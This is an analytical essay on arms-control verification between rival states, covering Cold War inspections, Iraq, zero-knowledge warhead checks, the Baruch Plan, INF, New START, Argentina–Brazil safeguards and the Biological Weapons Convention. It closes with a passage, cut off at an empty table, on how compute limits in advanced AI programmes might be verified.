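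American and Soviet officials recognised that inspections could expose their secrets. A 1951 CIA report observed that freer inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but would also disclose more American secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place for what became the INF Treaty, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. The two sides eventually settled for narrower inspections. Soviet political leaders changed their minds about inspection partly because they decided that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. A government's estimate of the danger of inspection may therefore depend on officials who would find it embarrassing.

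The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off was present in some very large arms races, but not that it caused all of that spending.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Coe and Vaynman's remaining case is Iraq, which ended in a war over weapons that no longer existed. After a coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) handled the rest. The Arms Control Association explains that the Council's resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq and linked the end of sanctions to its disarmament.

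Saddam Hussein chose to disarm without admitting how much he had built. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008), Iraq declared 48 operational missiles but kept 85 others, and declared no biological weapons. In March 1992, Iraq told UNSCOM that it had held weapons back and secretly destroyed them the previous summer. It had also destroyed many of the records, so it later had little evidence with which to convince inspectors.

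The inspectors nevertheless achieved a great deal. UNSCOM reported supervising the destruction of 48 operational missiles, 38,537 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, among other items. The Project on Defense Alternatives, an American research group, says that 16 buildings connected with nuclear weapons work and the entire Al-Hakam biological weapons plant were also destroyed. Most of the destruction was complete by 1996.

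In August 1995 Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and a former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan and talked to inspectors. Iraqi officials collected boxes of hidden documents, put them in a henhouse on Kamil's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there. The CIA later concluded that Iraq was really trying to come clean and that large-scale concealment ended that year. But at the time the new evidence convinced Western governments that Iraq was an expert deceiver and was probably hiding more, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, which draws on captured Iraqi records and later CIA assessments.

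UNSCOM's investigation of how Iraq had hidden its programmes brought inspectors close to Saddam himself, because the Special Security Organization that had concealed weapons work also protected his life. He also lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons activity. Meanwhile, the United States was helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman report that the CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had gathered intelligence through UNSCOM. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security.

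Iraq stopped cooperating with weapons inspectors in August 1998. In October the US Congress made the overthrow of Saddam's government official policy, and in December the inspectors left just before four days of American and British bombing. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq would face sanctions whether or not it admitted inspectors.

Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a new UN body and oversaw the destruction of about 65 missiles that slightly exceeded the permitted range. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Their search teams found no active weapons programmes, though they concluded that Saddam had hoped to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Over the following years American forces recovered nearly 5,000 chemical munitions, but these were left over from the 1980s.

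Many people concluded after the invasion that Saddam had been bluffing to deter Iran. Coe and Vaynman and *Sanctions with Inspectors* reject this account because the Iraqi records lack evidence for it. Coe and Vaynman emphasise Saddam's fear that inspection would help his enemies kill or overthrow him, while *Sanctions with Inspectors* emphasises his fear that each confession would bring more punishment and his growing belief that nothing he did would end the sanctions. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, adds that Iraq's leaders struggled to control their subordinates.

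These explanations fit different years. Until 1995 Iraq was hiding things, mainly evidence of its past programmes. The danger to Saddam's personal security explains more of the obstruction after that, when inspectors were investigating his guards and palaces.

Coe and Vaynman say that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. The second claim is too strong. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, President George W. Bush told senators in March 2002 that he was going to remove Saddam, and a year later he privately held that American forces would go in even if Saddam left. Debs and Monteiro think the main American motive was to stop Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Stieb (2023) says scholars who emphasise security still disagree with those who think Washington wanted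 to preserve and extend its dominance. Better verification in the 1990s could have prevented the war if security was the main motive, but if dominance was, it might only have removed the best public argument for invading.

Debs and Monteiro also doubt that inspectors could ever have proved that Iraq had no secret programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that the post-war search did settle the question, at a modest cost. But the searchers had free access because an invasion had removed the government. Their search showed that inspectors could answer the question, but under conditions Saddam would never have accepted.

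### Which technologies are hardest to inspect?

Almost all weapons technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, identify two features that determine how much this complicates arms control. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it between uses. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who examines one use may learn about many others.

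| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreement possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection of a narrow activity (nuclear material, chemical weapons) | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970) |

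They tested these predictions on 24 technologies, some of which changed category over time. Nuclear technology shows why integration matters. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so outsiders need to look inside. But inspectors at such a plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials in 1967 worried that inspectors sent by Moscow would steal nuclear trade secrets, but expressed no fear for their country's wider defences.

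The first satellites had narrow purposes that American intelligence could identify. By the late 1970s, armies and businesses depended on satellites for many tasks, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, which Washington regarded as civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting space systems could create an unacceptable risk of disclosing information.

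Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Coe and Vaynman, despite the shared author, about why American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but limited missiles in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the superpowers' decision to move their missiles from launch pads like those of space rockets into underground silos. The explanations are compatible, since better satellites could help distinguish missiles from space rockets only if their launch sites looked different. The case also suggests that states could make a technology easier to inspect by agreeing to build or deploy its military version differently from the civilian one.

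The dead zone contains only five technologies, and inspection may not be the decisive obstacle for all of them. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have limited mechanised armies, which depended on motor vehicles, one of the five, by banning civilian vehicles too, but the economic cost might have been too high. The dead zone also contains one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, though it has serious verification problems.

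Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, and suggest that states regulate its use instead of its possession. Under such rules, a state would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

### Managed access

States can also reduce the trade-off by changing what inspectors see. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would report only whether the host is complying. Both sides would have to trust that the third party was impartial and that no intelligence service had penetrated it, which many governments would find hard after UNSCOM.

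Managed access is inspection under agreed limits that let the host protect unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed something like this because it covers a huge civilian industry, whose companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect trade secrets. Any member can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The host must admit the inspectors unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop the inspection.

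Once the inspectors arrive, the host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and shut down computers. It can limit chemical analysis to a search for banned substances. It can also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings or rooms to inspect instead of seeing them all. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

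Choosing which rooms to inspect at random can work well. Suppose B has 50 similar rooms, five of which contain banned equipment, and A's inspectors may enter ten chosen at random. They have about a 69 percent chance of entering at least one of the five, while B keeps 40 rooms closed. If all the equipment is in one room, the chance of finding it falls to 20 percent.

A successful visit shows only that inspectors found nothing banned in the places they saw. A must still trust that the covered machine is irrelevant and that B did not clean the site beforehand. Inspectors can watch the exits soon after they arrive, but B may keep them outside the perimeter for up to 108 hours. B must trust the inspectors not to collect anything extra, and it cannot hide the location or layout of the buildings. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well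 managed access would work between hostile governments at a suspected weapons site.

### Yes-or-no instruments

An information barrier lets inspectors check a secret object without seeing the measurements. The radiation from a nuclear warhead, for example, can show whether the warhead is genuine but can also reveal its design, so covering the warhead isn't enough. Instead, the detector and its computer sit inside a sealed, shielded box. The computer compares the reading with agreed thresholds and lights a green or red lamp, and the inspector sees only the lamp.

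Negotiators of the INF Treaty used a sensor at a Soviet missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA applied a similar idea to plutonium from weapons by developing information barriers. Britain and Norway later built an information barrier together, so that neither had to accept a machine designed entirely by the other.

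A green light proves only that an object met the test's thresholds. If the test is for more than a certain mass of weapons-grade plutonium, a large enough lump of it in a box would pass too. A test that compares each object with a stored measurement of a real warhead is much harder to fool, but the machine must then hold data that B badly wants to keep secret.

The equipment is the hardest thing to trust. A has to be sure that B has not installed a hidden switch that turns the green lamp on, and B has to be sure that A has not installed a hidden memory or transmitter. Once the box has measured a real warhead, B will not let A take it apart, because it may contain secret data. So the two sides can build ten identical boxes and let A choose five to dismantle before any measurement. If B has tampered with five of the ten, A's chance of missing all of them is one in 252, provided that A can recognise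 tampering.

Modern chips are difficult to check for tampering because a malicious change can be hidden among millions of tiny components. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype warhead inspection device built around the 6502, a processor from 1975 that powered early home computers. The processor's designers could not have foreseen this use, and its circuits are large enough to examine under a microscope. Confidential checks on AI chips also require trust in the hardware, but they cannot rely on such a simple processor.

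### Zero-knowledge warhead verification

In 2014, Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed keeping the secret out of the instrument altogether. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, where one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Their paper in *Nature*, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, uses marbles to explain the method.

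Suppose B has two cups and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number, which is 63. B secretly prepares two buckets with 37 marbles in each. A chooses which bucket goes with which cup, and B pours each cup into its bucket. A counts 100 marbles in each bucket and learns only that the cups matched. If the cups held 63 and 60, B could try to cheat by preparing buckets of 37 and 40, but half the time A would pair them the other way round and count 103 and 97. After five rounds with fresh buckets, a cheating B would have about a 3 percent chance of going undetected.

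For warheads, the cups are replaced by a reference warhead and a warhead that B has submitted for inspection. Neutrons pass through each object and hit an array of detectors behind it, producing a picture that would reveal the design. B therefore preloads each set of detectors with the negative of the expected picture. A randomly chooses which set of detectors to use with each object. If the objects match, the negative and the picture add up to the same total everywhere, and A sees a uniform grey.

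B also has to hide the random variation in the counts. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its average. If B loaded an exact number into each detector, A could repeat the measurement and use the remaining variation to estimate how many neutrons had come through the warhead at that point. B therefore loads counts that also follow a Poisson distribution. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson, so both the average and the variation are the same across the whole field.

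The detectors contain droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. They need no electronics, which makes it harder for B to hide a switch in them or for A to hide a memory. A can examine the detectors after a successful test because the final counts reveal no secret.

The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. In 2016 Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico tested the method with arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and could tell whether two arrangements matched without revealing either one. In 2018 Jayson Vavrek, Brian Henderson and Areg Danagoulian at MIT tested a related method that uses a beam of high-energy photons to identify particular isotopes. The host places a foil of secret composition in the path of the radiation, so the detector records only a mixture of the warhead's signal and the foil's. The MIT system distinguished objects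 containing uranium from fakes containing lead, but neither team used a real warhead.

The method still leaves some risk for an honest B. If B places a genuine warhead slightly out of position, the field will not be uniform, and the error may expose part of the design. B also has to make sure nobody has hidden another detector in the room.

The more basic problem for A is that the test proves only that two objects match. If the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass. A could choose the reference at random from warheads on missiles already on duty, since B would take a great risk by arming its own missiles with fakes. But A would then need access to those missiles and would have to watch the chosen warhead continuously until the test. Even a match gives A no information about warheads that B has never declared.

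## What have inspection and joint control achieved between rivals?

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and bomb laboratories, so that almost no dangerous national programmes would be left to inspect. The plan failed within a year. Rival states have since tried more modest arrangements, from counting each other's missiles to unverified promises not to make a weapon.

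### Owning the dangerous steps

Five consultants to the State Department devised the plan, including David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, they say that they first looked for an inspection system that would be enough by itself and gave up. Guarding against theft at a single gaseous-diffusion enrichment plant would take an estimated 300 inspectors if a national government ran the plant. The work would be dreary and attract few good scientists. Yet the inspectors would have to know as much as the people they were watching, because they could not look intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

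The consultants worried more about rivalry between nations. A civilian uranium industry and a bomb programme follow the same steps most of the way. If each nation runs its own industry, its neighbours have only its word that it will stop short of a bomb, and their suspicion gives them a reason to start secret programmes of their own.

The consultants therefore divided the field into dangerous and safe activities. An Atomic Development Authority would carry out all the dangerous ones: mining, refining and enriching uranium, making plutonium, and researching explosives. Nations could keep radioactive tracers, small research reactors and, eventually, power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which was supposed to be very hard to turn into a bomb.

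This division makes an inspector's job much easier. Under an ordinary ban, a national enrichment plant is legal and the inspector has to show that its owner is misusing it, whereas under the Authority the plant is a violation whatever its owner wants it for. In the earlier example of false alarms, only 49 percent of alarms were real, because the test wrongly accused 5 percent of honest states. If joint ownership cut that rate to 0.1 percent, 98 percent of alarms would be real, and other governments could respond without months of clarification.

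The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in. The consultants proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would have similar ones and would not have to fall behind. The others could then respond, but only because several powers would be equally able to start making bombs.

The plan also had a technical weakness, since it relied on denaturing to make power reactors safe. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium, which was supposed to be unsuitable. The consultants had warned that the boundary between safe and dangerous would move. Every route to a bomb began with uranium, which gave them one great advantage that recent proposals for a joint AI institution would have to find a substitute for.

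### Why did Moscow refuse?

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added punishment for violators. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had deliberately said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their plan as hinging on Soviet-American cooperation. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" that no state could veto. He argued that time would be short, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

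Abolishing the veto would probably not have made punishment more certain, since a UN vote could not have forced any country to fight the Soviet Union. But it would have let a mostly pro-American majority authorise such a war, which gave Moscow good reason to object.

The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle. The Authority's first task would be to survey and control raw materials, so foreign geologists would be at work in the Soviet Union early on. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Barnard and colleagues presented this as an advantage, because the plants would still be in America if the plan broke down during the transition. But if the plan collapsed in its fourth year, the Soviet Union would have lost four years of work while the United States still had its bombs. The Soviet Union raced instead, and tested a bomb a little over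 three years after Baruch's speech.

Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and only then consider how to check compliance. Under this proposal the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

Historians disagree about whether better terms could have produced a deal. Soviet documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved an offer of permanent international inspection in November 1946. The offer could be read as a missed chance for agreement, but it may have been meant to win an argument, because a scientific adviser had complained a few weeks earlier that the Soviet position looked weak for seeming to oppose verification. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not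 have given up building his own bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American ones.

Other historians put more of the blame on Washington, or on both governments. Barton Bernstein, for example, argued that neither government would take the risks the other required. The US Department of Energy finds that American officials never considered concessions on the Authority or the order of steps. So nobody tested whether Stalin would have accepted a plan that limited the American stockpile from the first day. The chance looks very small to me, but my only evidence is that no known Soviet document points to it and that Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945.

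Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, review the years 1944 to 1951 and find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. However, most of the ten had no bomb programme, so they had little to give up by supporting the proposals.

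### Counting and destroying missiles: the INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union first admitted each other's inspectors to missile bases and factories under the INF Treaty, which they signed in December 1987. The treaty banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles, so inspectors who found one after the deadline did not have to determine what it was for. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had proposed simplifying inspection in the same way. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States 846.

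| Type of inspection | What inspectors did |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Checked each side's opening declaration of its missiles and sites |
| Elimination | Watched the other side burn, crush or blow up its missiles |
| Close-out | Confirmed that a site had stopped missile work |
| Short-notice | Returned to declared sites 20 times a year for three years, then 15 for five years and 10 for five more |
| Factory gate | Lived beside one missile plant in each country and checked what left it |

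Each side could make up to 185 short-notice inspections over thirteen years. These covered only sites that the other side had declared, so the Soviet Union could in principle have hidden some missiles elsewhere. But the treaty banned flight tests, which are hard to hide from satellites and radar. Without them, a hidden force would have grown less reliable every year, and its crews could not have practised launching its missiles.

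Political change clearly came before inspection here. In 1981 the United States had proposed eliminating these missiles. Perkovich, in *No Losers*, says that one motive was to win support in Congress for new weapons, and that Gorbachev's government surprised everyone by agreeing six years later. The American goal had hardly changed by then, but the Soviet Union had a new leadership, and Gorbachev had begun to make concessions without waiting for American ones.

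The inspections ended on schedule in May 2001. By the American account, Russia later tested the disputed 9M729 missile, flying it beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher and then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The treaty allowed missiles meant for ships or aircraft to fly long distances from fixed test launchers, so Russia could make both sets of tests look legal. The United States could no longer send inspectors and did not want to reveal all its intelligence.

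The treaty also didn't cover China and several other countries, which were free to build the missiles that Russia and the United States had given up. Perkovich suggests that a state may cheat when the military balance has moved against it since the signing, and that Russia may have seen the INF Treaty this way. This suggests that more inspectors would have exposed the problem without solving it, though it doesn't excuse the violation.

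### From START to New START

A limit is harder to verify than a ban because inspectors have to count the permitted weapons. START, which the superpowers signed in July 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. It generally assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so the parties could calculate warhead totals by counting missiles.

New START, which took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted the warheads each missile actually carried. The two sides exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed a weapon, sending more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons.

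Inspectors visiting a missile base first received a list of how many warheads each missile carried. They then chose one missile, and the host opened its nose. Covers hid the warheads' design, but the inspectors could count them and compare the total with the list.

This sampling would catch a large violation much more easily than a small one. Suppose Russia had 400 missiles and secretly put three extra warheads on each of 40, adding 120 warheads, or about 8 percent of the limit. If inspectors picked missiles at random, ten visits a year would give them a 65 percent chance of finding at least one overloaded missile that year. If Russia had overloaded only four missiles, the chance would be about 10 percent, but twelve extra warheads would hardly matter.

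The inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The two sides had completed 328 when the pandemic halted inspections in 2020, and they never resumed. When President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, he said that Russia could not admit American inspectors while Washington and its allies sought its defeat in Ukraine, as the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts. Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier, and Putin accused the West of asking to inspect the same kind of site that it was helping Ukraine attack. Inspectors would probably have learned little about targets that satellites had not already shown. But the accusation fits Coe and Vaynman's explanation of Cold War failures, in which a government fears that an inspection will help someone attack it.

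Russia promised to keep to the numerical limits after the suspension, and both governments said they did so. In early 2025, however, the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024. American officials could have been more certain with inspections and data exchanges.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if the United States did too. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, replied that a treaty with only one nuclear power was inappropriate. He cited China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). China has refused to join, and Russia says that any wider treaty should also cover Britain and France. China is projected to have about 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with roughly 4,000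 each for the United States and Russia, so a common limit would either let China build up or require the other two to cut deeply.

No binding agreement has replaced the treaty. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. American and Russian commanders also agreed to restore a high-level military channel closed since 2021. But when the six months ran out in August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had turned down Moscow's offer on the limits and that there was no dialogue. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman was still complaining that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

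The United States and Russia can still use satellites to count each other's silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. New START's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites has lapsed along with its limits.

### How Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil are the clearest case of rivals who opened their nuclear programmes to each other. Both had military governments in the 1970s and refused to join the NPT, which they thought unfair. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same in 1987. Neither had let international inspectors into these plants.

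Argentina and Brazil had already begun to settle their wider rivalry. In 1979 they resolved a long quarrel over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 their military rulers signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. Elected presidents took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and in November 1985 they issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy. In 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, invited his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, to the secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney showed Alfonsín a Brazilian plant the following year.

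These visits were symbolic and could not show what else either country was doing. Brazil's armed forces kept a separate nuclear programme outside international inspection, and in 1986 a Brazilian newspaper reported that they had drilled deep shafts at an air force site in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test. President Fernando Collor publicly closed the site in September 1990. Two months later the two countries agreed to set up a common system of accounting for nuclear material.

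In July 1991 Brazil and Argentina signed a treaty that banned nuclear explosives of any kind and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. Most work in their own country's nuclear industry or regulator and join ABACC for particular missions. They compare the operator's records with what is on site, weigh and measure material, and maintain seals and cameras. This comes close to what Barnard and colleagues wanted, since the inspectors understand the plants as well as the operators do.

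The IAEA joined the arrangement through a four-way agreement in December 1991. It usually inspects alongside ABACC but reaches its own conclusions, which reassures other countries that the two neighbours are not covering for each other.

The system has lasted more than thirty years, through economic crises and very different governments, but it has gaps. Neither country has accepted the Additional Protocol, so inspectors have less access to undeclared sites than they had in Iran under the 2015 deal. In 2004 Brazil screened its centrifuges at Resende from view to protect the design, and the inspectors settled for limited access and checks on the material going in and out. Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, whose fuel would need special arrangements because the navy won't want inspectors on board.

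The experience of Argentina and Brazil may carry over only partly to the United States and China. Neither Argentina nor Brazil had a bomb, and neither country's leaders seem to have thought the other was about to get one. Both countries were short of money, and neither needed nuclear weapons against a third country. In terms of the illustrative model, *r* and *L* were both low, so a moderate chance of warning was enough. Great powers would start with more suspicion and more to lose, and each would also worry about other rivals.

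The method may carry over to great powers better than the result. Two such powers could train inspectors from each other's industries and have a third body check their work. They could also start visits before agreeing on a treaty, as long as neither side mistakes those visits for verification.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The ban also depends largely on purpose. A state may keep dangerous microbes for vaccines or defence, so an observer who finds a tank of anthrax still has to establish what it is for.

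The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In the 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes and factories, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some respected American scientists found the story plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, when the convention had been in force for fourteen years.

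The lack of inspection also hurt the United States, which had given up biological weapons in 1969 but had no accepted way to prove it. Many Soviet officials assumed that the American programme had continued in secret. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist, visited former American weapons sites in December 1991. He later wrote that the visit convinced him the programme had ended, but that his superiors still wanted a report that it was continuing.

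British and American experts had visited four Soviet institutes in January of that year. Their hosts obstructed them, but they still found strong evidence of weapons work, including large chambers for testing aerosols. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992, and the three countries agreed to exchange visits to each other's sites. The visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s without the British or Americans entering Russia's military laboratories.

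From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant sites and accept visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and the talks collapsed. American officials said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence work and company secrets at risk. Several allies thought weak verification was better than none.

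The Soviet case partly supports both views. Even obstructed visits produced useful evidence about a programme of that size, but a defector had told the visitors where to go. A small programme inside an ordinary vaccine plant would be much harder to find. In 2022 the members set up a new working group to discuss verification and other matters.

### Does arms control work only when it is least needed?

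The strategist Colin Gray thought that arms control results from better relations between states rather than causing them. He used to ask, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?", a line quoted in the foreword to Dodge's study. In his view, hostile states will not agree to limits that matter because they want weapons for use against each other. Once they stop being hostile, they can agree easily but hardly need to. Dodge adds that negotiating could never by itself improve Soviet-American relations.

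The illustrative model makes this objection precise, because A needs no warning when *r* is below 25 percent. If B admits inspectors only when relations are that good, they will arrive when A does not need them. They become useful if they are still there when relations worsen.

The table gives a rough judgement of how each arrangement did against the six conditions for waiting.

| | Baruch Plan (on paper) | INF | New START | Argentina and Brazil | Biological weapons |
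|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timely warning | Yes | Until 2001 | Until 2020 | At declared sites | No |
| Response still possible | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through defences |
| Inspection does not help an attacker | Not in Moscow's view | Yes | Russia denied it in 2023 | Yes | No inspection |
| Limits cost less than racing | Not for Moscow | At first | Yes, until China's build-up | Yes | Not for Moscow |
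| Lasts through changes of government | Never began | For 31 years | For 15 years | So far | On paper only |
| Covers secret sites and third states | Yes | No | No | Partly | Third states only on paper |

Gray's account fits the start of these arrangements well. The Baruch Plan failed when it was most needed. The INF Treaty was signed only after Gorbachev came to power, and Argentina and Brazil created ABACC more than a decade after they began to settle their disputes. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a government may sign a ban in a period of better relations and then ignore it, but the convention had no inspections, so we can learn little from it about whether they work.

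Perkovich replies that political relations and arms control strengthen each other. He cites a secret letter of January 1967 in which President Lyndon Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that a race in missile defences would bring both countries "colossal costs" without making them safer. The letter began the process that led to the 1972 agreements on missiles and missile defences. The two governments were on poor terms in 1967, and the United States was fighting a Soviet-backed state in Vietnam. Dodge answers that Moscow greatly increased its warheads after 1972. The agreements capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so they are not evidence that hostile powers can agree on limits that seriously constrain them.

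New START is better evidence against Gray, because its inspections continued after relations worsened. American and Russian inspectors kept visiting each other's bases for six years after the annexation of Crimea, when verified numbers were useful because each government had much more reason to suspect the other than in 2010. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and did not resume, and the war in Ukraine ended any realistic chance that they would.

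## What could inspectors check in an advanced AI programme?

Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. An AI programme produces a model, a computer file of billions of numbers called weights, which its owner can copy as often as they like. But producing the file takes a great deal of equipment, so most proposals for verifying an AI agreement concentrate on the equipment.

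### What can outsiders see?

Developers train the most capable models on specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and that three firms make the fast memory they need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59. Because so few companies can make the chips, inspectors could follow new ones from the factory to the data centre.

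Chips that have already left the factory are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of just 15 percent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites.

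Satellites can find big data centres by their cooling equipment. One computer program recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers working with public images. But Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that outsiders could not rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state were actively hiding it.

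Satellites cannot show which algorithms a developer is using, what a model's weights contain or what the model is for. The same data centre could train a model to help programmers or to attack computer networks, and one model could do both. Many proposals therefore limit the computing power, or compute, that a developer may use to train a model. This is a substitute for limiting dangerous abilities, which developers often discover only after training.

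### How much warning would a compute limit give?

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip performs. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ of these a second at best, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more. A data centre with 100,000 H100s performs 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second and would reach the limit in about 29 days. With 10,000 chips it would take about 290 days.

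In the earlier example of monthly inspections, A needed nine months to detect a violation, clarify it and respond. That is just short enough for the run on 10,000 chips but far too long for the run on 100,000. The larger site is easier to see, and its construction gives A extra warning unless B already has a commercial data centre of that size.

The warning also shrinks as developers learn to reach the same ability with less compute. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies these rates to a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

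| | 100,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
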